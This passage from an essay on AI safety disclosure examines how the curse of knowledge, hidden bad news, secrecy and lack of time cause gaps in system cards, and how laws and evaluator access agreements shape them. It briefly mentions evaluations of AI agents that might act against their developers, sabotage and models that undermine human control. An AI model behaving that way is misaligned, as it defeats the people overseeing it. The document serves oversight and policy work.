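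Simula's other main complaint is that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because they depend on internal testing tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Anthropic also didn't explicitly tell users about a background security measure that reduces the model's performance on advanced tasks. Clearer writing wouldn't make the results reproducible, and the failure to tell users looks deliberate. Simula does credit Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test material that got into its training data.

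### Rules with more than one reading

Developers also publish safety frameworks that commit them to certain precautions if a model becomes dangerous enough. Outsiders can hold a company to these commitments only if both sides interpret them the same way.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI denied breaking the framework. It reportedly called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it didn't think this one could do.

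If the people who wrote the rule had that second condition in mind, they could easily have missed that the text didn't make it clear, which would be a textbook case of the curse of knowledge. But OpenAI's reading was also the one that cleared it of the accusation, and people don't reliably remember what they originally meant once they know how things turned out. A pre-release document in which staff applied the narrower reading would be much better evidence than an explanation given afterwards.

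More precise wording can reduce such disputes, though it may be harder to read. Anthropic replaced some short definitions of its risk thresholds with more detailed ones in its August 2026 report. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording on automated AI research "harder to parse but fine". He was more worried about the new definition for biological weapons, which was specific enough for him to see that it considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts and ignores other ways a model might help.

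A company could make a precise rule easier to understand by adding examples of models that would and wouldn't fall under it. Writing the examples would also force its staff to notice conditions they had assumed but never written down.

### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have compared what AI developers expect auditors to understand from a safety document with what the auditors actually understand. METR's reviews provide much of the evidence about auditors' understanding, because they identify passages that expert readers couldn't follow. But nobody seems to have asked Anthropic's writers beforehand which passages those would be. Two dozen questions could therefore mean that the writers badly overestimated their clarity, or that they had expected even more questions.

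Anthropic may already have material for a rough substitute. Its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed drafts of both sabotage reports. A researcher could take the unstated steps and definitions that METR noticed, check how many the internal team had also listed, and do the same for weak arguments. If the internal team was good at finding weak arguments but missed most of the unstated steps, its inside knowledge would be a likely reason.

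The comparison wouldn't measure what the writers expected. The two lists also aren't independent, because METR received drafts of the internal reviews while it was working on its own review. Anthropic's staff may have been the first to point out some of the gaps METR noticed.

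## Why information is left out, and what laws and access agreements reward

A writer who thinks readers already know a fact has little reason to state it. The curse of knowledge could therefore lead a company to leave out information even if it wants auditors to know everything. But a company may also leave out a fact because it looks bad, because it would help competitors or attackers, or because nobody had time to check it before the release. Feedback from confused readers helps a writer who has misjudged what they know, but it does little to change a company that is hiding something.

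### How misjudging readers could lead to omissions

Camerer and colleagues suggested that the curse of knowledge makes passing on expertise seem less necessary. They didn't model the decision, but a simple model shows how this could work. Let $p$ be the share of auditors who would work out a fact without being told, and let $b$ be the value to the developer of every auditor knowing it. Stating the fact informs the other $1-p$, so it is worth $b(1-p)$. The developer should state it if this exceeds the effort of checking the sentence and getting it approved.

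The developer has to estimate $p$, though, and the curse makes the estimate too high. If every fully informed auditor would know the fact, a developer with bias index $w$ estimates $p + w(1-p)$. The developer therefore thinks that stating the fact is worth only

$$b\,[1 - p - w(1-p)] = (1-w)\,b\,(1-p)$$

The curse of knowledge multiplies the apparent benefit by $1-w$. In the invented example of the test with safeguards off, 30% of auditors infer the setting, the developer expects 80% to, and $w$ is about 0.71. Suppose the developer would spend up to an hour to make sure that every auditor knew. Telling the 70% who don't know is then worth 42 minutes, but the developer thinks only 20% don't know and so values it at 12. If adding the sentence takes 20 minutes, the developer leaves it out, believing it isn't worth the time.

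Under this model, the curse of knowledge matters most for facts that take some effort to include, such as those that need another team's permission. If adding a sentence takes almost no effort, even a badly biased developer should add it. In practice, though, people don't weigh up every sentence, and they may never think to state a fact that seems obvious to them.

The same bias can make developers more willing to disclose bad news, because they underestimate how many auditors the disclosure will alarm. Suppose a developer would rather auditors didn't learn of a poor result but thinks 80% of them will notice it anyway. It expects an open statement to alarm only the other 20%, but if only 30% would have noticed, the statement will alarm 70%. The seller of a defective product can make the same mistake.

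Camerer and colleagues thought this could narrow information gaps in markets. Investment bankers, for example, know more about the securities they sell than the public does. If they assume that buyers share this knowledge, they will charge too much for good securities and too little for bad ones, so prices will partly reflect facts that buyers can't see. Camerer and colleagues also cite bargaining experiments in which only one person knew how much money there was to divide. That person should have made the same offer regardless of the amount, to avoid revealing it, but people offered more when there was more to divide.

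Documents probably don't benefit much from this effect. A seller has to name a price, which can reflect private knowledge, but a developer can leave a test setting out of a document. The closest thing to a price is a decision, such as a risk rating or a release date. A developer who assumes that everyone can see a weakness might rate the model more cautiously, which would protect the public somewhat. But the same developer might not mention the weakness, and auditors can't check the rating unless they know the reason for it.

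### Silence and needless complexity

Economists argue that hiding bad news shouldn't work. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the seller can either prove the number or stay silent. If buyers assumed that silent sellers were average, they would expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would reveal it. Buyers would then expect a 2 from the remaining silent sellers, so sellers with a 3 would also reveal it. That would leave 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would reveal it too. In the end, only sellers with a 1 would stay silent, and buyers would know that silence meant a 1.

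By this logic, an auditor should assume the worst about anything missing from a system card. But the argument works only if readers know that the company has the information, and often they can't tell whether it ran a test. It also assumes that companies leave information out deliberately. Some companies in the Transparency Index had never mentioned that they used no outside labour to prepare their training data, so an auditor who assumed the worst about them would have been wrong.

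Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the argument in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a game much like this example. Senders saw a secret number and could report it truthfully or say nothing. They earned more when receivers guessed high, while receivers earned more for guessing accurately. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, which worked because many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. For example, if half of receivers take silence to mean a 3 and the other half a 1, the average guess is 2, so a sender with a 1 gains by saying nothing.

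Senders also stated what they expected receivers to do. Their expectations were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. This is evidence against the curse of knowledge, because senders who overestimated how much receivers knew would have expected them to infer what was withheld, and would have had less reason to withhold it.

An accurate average can hide errors in both directions, though. The curse of knowledge should make senders with a 1 expect lower guesses than receivers actually make, and senders with a 5 expect higher ones. A sender can also remember that one number is secret much more easily than a developer can remember which of several hundred facts about a test are known only inside the company.

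Forcing companies to disclose doesn't solve the problem if they can choose how to do it. In an experiment in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), senders had to report their number truthfully but could make the report needlessly complex, for instance by giving a string of numbers that the receiver had to add up. They did so more than half the time. This usually benefited them, because receivers made systematic mistakes with complex reports. According to the paper's published version, receivers may have been naive about why senders chose complexity, or overconfident about their own ability to deal with it.

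Rules that require precision might help. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann found, in a model and an experiment, that requiring senders to be precise conveys more information and leaves naive receivers better off. A rule for system cards might require a developer to give a model's score and the test conditions instead of writing that its performance was "limited".

But complexity doesn't prove bad intentions. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* points out that managers sometimes make company reports more complex to give more detailed and precise information, and sometimes to stop investors from understanding them. A 200-page system card could be complex for either reason.

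### Telling an oversight from a secret

The possible causes of an omission predict different patterns, which an auditor could look for:

| | Curse of knowledge | Hiding bad news | Secrecy or security | Lack of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts are missing | Those that seem obvious to insiders, good or bad | Those that make the model or company look bad | Those that would help competitors or attackers | Those that take work to collect |
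| What happens when someone asks | The developer answers and adds the fact | The developer delays, answers vaguely or refuses | The developer answers in confidence or gives a reason for refusing | The developer adds the fact later |
| Could the writer have listed the gap beforehand? | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |

To compare missing good news with missing bad news, an auditor has to know how much of each there was to report. Suppose auditors need 100 facts about a model, 70 reassuring and 30 worrying. A developer who leaves out a tenth of each kind omits 7 reassuring facts and 3 worrying ones, while one who hides bad news might omit 2 and 12. Someone who has only the published card can't work out what share of each kind was left out, but an evaluator inside the company may be able to.

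The auditor also needs many cases to tell a pattern from chance. The three faults in Anthropic's summary of its staff survey all made the model look safer. If each fault had been equally likely to go either way, that would still have happened one time in eight. With ten faults, it would happen only about once in a thousand times.

Whether a company answers when asked is less informative. The question draws attention to the gap, so a company that had hoped nobody would notice may answer because refusing would look worse. A quick answer could therefore follow either an oversight or a failed attempt to hide something. Comparing how quickly the company answers different questions would help more. If it supplies reassuring information within days but takes months to supply worrying information, misjudging its readers is probably not the only reason for the gaps.

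If information is still missing after someone asks for it, the developer isn't necessarily hiding bad news. Anthropic says it keeps some safety information from the public because malicious actors could use it, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Two of METR's reports suggest that commercial secrecy matters a great deal.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would act against the companies' intentions. Each company could decide which of its non-public information METR published, but METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions.

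By contrast, Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence in that autumn's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Both projects involved METR and Anthropic. Unlike evidence that a model misbehaves, which may be embarrassing, evidence about how to do research faster is valuable to competitors. The contrast therefore fits Anthropic's stated reason better than it fits the curse of knowledge or a general habit of hiding bad news, although the two projects also had different terms.

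Secrecy can also make the remaining text less clear. METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. A reader who struggled with those descriptions might blame METR for forgetting its audience, when METR knew exactly what readers were missing.

Accusations of hiding bad news are harder to check. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports a claim that OpenAI held back unfavourable economic research. OpenAI denies this and says it has expanded its economic research. The dispute isn't about safety documents, and outsiders can't settle it without knowing what the company decided not to publish.

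Lack of time is the easiest cause to confuse with the curse of knowledge, because developers will readily fill either kind of gap after the release. As the last row of the table suggests, a company could separate the two by asking its writers, just before publication, to list everything they know is missing. Writers who ran out of time can list the experiment that nobody has written up yet, but writers under the curse of knowledge won't list the safeguard setting, because they think the card already makes it clear.

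### What the laws reward

None of the main laws on advanced AI models requires developers to test whether anyone understands their documents. The last row of this table shows that such a requirement is possible:

| | Largest penalty | Must the writer avoid misleading readers? | Must readers be able to understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, when answering the regulator's requests | Only businesses that build on the model |
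| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Yes, with an exception for good faith | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | It penalises false statements | No |
| EU rules on medicine leaflets | No approval to sell the medicine | Yes | Yes, and companies have to consult patients |

The EU AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested them, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also give businesses that build products on the models enough information to have "a good understanding" of what the models can and can't do. This comprehension standard doesn't cover auditors or regulators, and the Act doesn't set out a way to test whether it has been met.

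The fines are large enough for companies to take seriously. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine if a company intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses to provide information or access to a model, or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a request.

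Because the fines cover negligence, they could apply to omissions caused by the curse of knowledge. A developer who omits the safeguard setting because it seems obvious isn't misleading anyone on purpose, but the Commission might decide that a careful company would have checked. If so, a record of testing the document on outside readers would be a useful defence, and the law would indirectly reward developers for writing documents that outsiders understand. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so it is still unclear how strictly it will treat honest omissions.

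The AI Office can also discuss what it needs with a company before making a formal request. The company might learn from this discussion that the Office has misread something, but the Office doesn't have to explain how it has interpreted a document.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. They must describe how they ran their evaluations and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, to help readers interpret the results independently.

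These samples are a good safeguard against the curse of knowledge because they don't depend on the writer's sense of what needs explaining. If one of them contains a filter's standard refusal message, an auditor can see that the safeguards were on, even if the text never says so. But five samples may not be enough. If the filter blocked 20% of the answers, the chance that five random samples would include at least one blocked answer is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%.

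The Code also eases deadlines by allowing a company acting in good faith to send an interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later. The extra time could help writers find unclear passages, but it also means the regulator gets the full argument after the public gets the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly rewards publishing on time and telling the truth. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new advanced model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They can include this report in a system card. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally.

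SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Whether a statement is misleading depends on what readers take from it, so in principle the rule could cover a true sentence that almost everyone misunderstands. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which probably describes most errors caused by the curse of knowledge. The exemption seems fair, since punishing honest mistakes could make companies say less, but it also gives them little reason to look for those mistakes.

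The law's rules on redactions may be more useful for identifying why information is missing. A company can remove information from the documents it has to publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but where possible it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. It also has to keep the full version for five years. A marked redaction can't be an oversight, because someone knew about the fact and decided to remove it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five such passages in an earlier Anthropic report, all of which METR could read but the public couldn't. If a company follows the rule and marks everything it removes on purpose, the unmarked gaps are more likely to be oversights.

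New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the state can sue them for failing to file reports or for making false statements. The Act also creates an oversight office that will publish annual reports on the companies. These reports could show developers how a regulator understood their documents, if the office explains how it interpreted them as well as what it concluded.

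Medicine has a stricter system. A company that wants to sell a drug in the EU has to consult patients about the leaflet and give the regulator the results. The European Commission's guideline suggests asking people factual questions about the leaflet. The aim is for 90% of them to find the answer and 90% of those to show they understand it, so that at least 81% do both. These tests don't catch every problem, and a leaflet is far shorter than a system card. But an AI regulator could easily set a similar target for a system card's ten most important claims, and test those claims on people like the auditors who will rely on them.

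### What the access agreements reward

Agreements with outside evaluators give companies a chance to hear how an expert reader understood their documentation, which the laws mostly don't. But the terms mainly cover what evaluators can see and publish.

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about safety. It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

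METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research shows how evaluators can limit the damage from redactions. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the removed material. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This tells readers that something is missing and roughly how much it matters. But Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

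Anthropic has to read METR's draft to decide what to redact, so it learns how expert readers have interpreted its evidence. This feedback is useful but incidental. Staff looking for trade secrets may not notice a misunderstanding, and even if they correct METR's draft, the passage that caused the misunderstanding may stay in Anthropic's own report.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower, giving each evaluator the access OpenAI considers necessary for that evaluator's assessment. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

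The most detailed public terms are those of Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule may be hard to enforce when a finding is both unfavourable and confidential, but Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

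Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. To get confirmation, Apollo presumably has to write down what it thinks it heard, and OpenAI has to decide whether that is right. This is close to the best available test for misunderstandings, in which a reader restates a claim and the writer corrects it.

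But the rule covers conversations rather than documents, and it seems designed more to control what Apollo can attribute to OpenAI than to improve anyone's understanding. If OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, the public couldn't tell whether Apollo had misunderstood or OpenAI wanted to withhold information. The same procedure could be more useful if a company applied it to a draft system card.

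*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay would help when the problem is an unclear passage, because the company could correct it before it misled other readers. But if evaluators then report only on the corrected text, nobody else will learn how often the company misjudges its readers. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing the original sentence next to the new one, as METR did with the summary of Anthropic's staff survey.

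The other evaluators may give less feedback about documents. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Transluce is reviewing the tests themselves and will report to both OpenAI and the public. It might notice if a system card misdescribes a test, but that isn't the project's purpose.

All these evaluators will also become insiders to some extent. After four months at OpenAI, Apollo's staff will know the company's internal terms and may start using them without explanation. Their public reports will then need a test reader who hasn't worked there.

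### Whether liability makes documents longer and less clear

A company that is penalized for omissions but not for excess length has good reason to add every caveat its lawyers suggest. The extra text can leave an auditor knowing less, as with the longer card that states more facts but makes them harder to find. Minor caveats that look as important as the main findings would make this worse.

Hindsight could increase the pressure to add caveats. Camerer and colleagues suggest that judges and juries may blame a defendant too much because the harm looks predictable once it has happened. A company that expects this would want to mention every remote risk somewhere.

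The same bias could protect a company that buried a warning. A judge who knows that a filter failed can easily find the sentence about filters on page 94, and may think that any competent auditor would have noticed it. Hindsight might make courts too harsh on companies that left a warning out and too lenient on those that hid it in a long document. Nobody seems to have tested this with safety documents, but it would be easy to tell half of a group about the accident and then ask everyone how noticeable the warning was.

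The experiment on complex reports suggests that requiring senders to tell the truth isn't enough, because its senders were under that requirement and still confused their readers. Expertise may not protect readers either. *Complex disclosures can backfire, even for sophisticated investors* (University of South Florida, 2026) describes research in which sophisticated investors may rationally ignore complicated disclosures. An auditor with a week to review a system card could likewise decide to ignore its appendices.

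Liability can also lead companies to explain less. A company can't make a misleading statement about something it never mentions, so its lawyers may delete explanations that no law requires. These could include the intermediate steps of an argument, which METR often had to ask Anthropic to supply. At worst, lawyers would add caveats and remove reasons, making the document longer but harder to assess.

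Regulators could reduce this risk by letting companies correct unclear passages without admitting that the original broke the law. Otherwise, a company that learns of a misreading has a reason to insist that the sentence was always clear. American courts follow a similar principle for repairs. A person suing over an accident generally can't use safety improvements the company made to its product afterwards as proof that it had been negligent.
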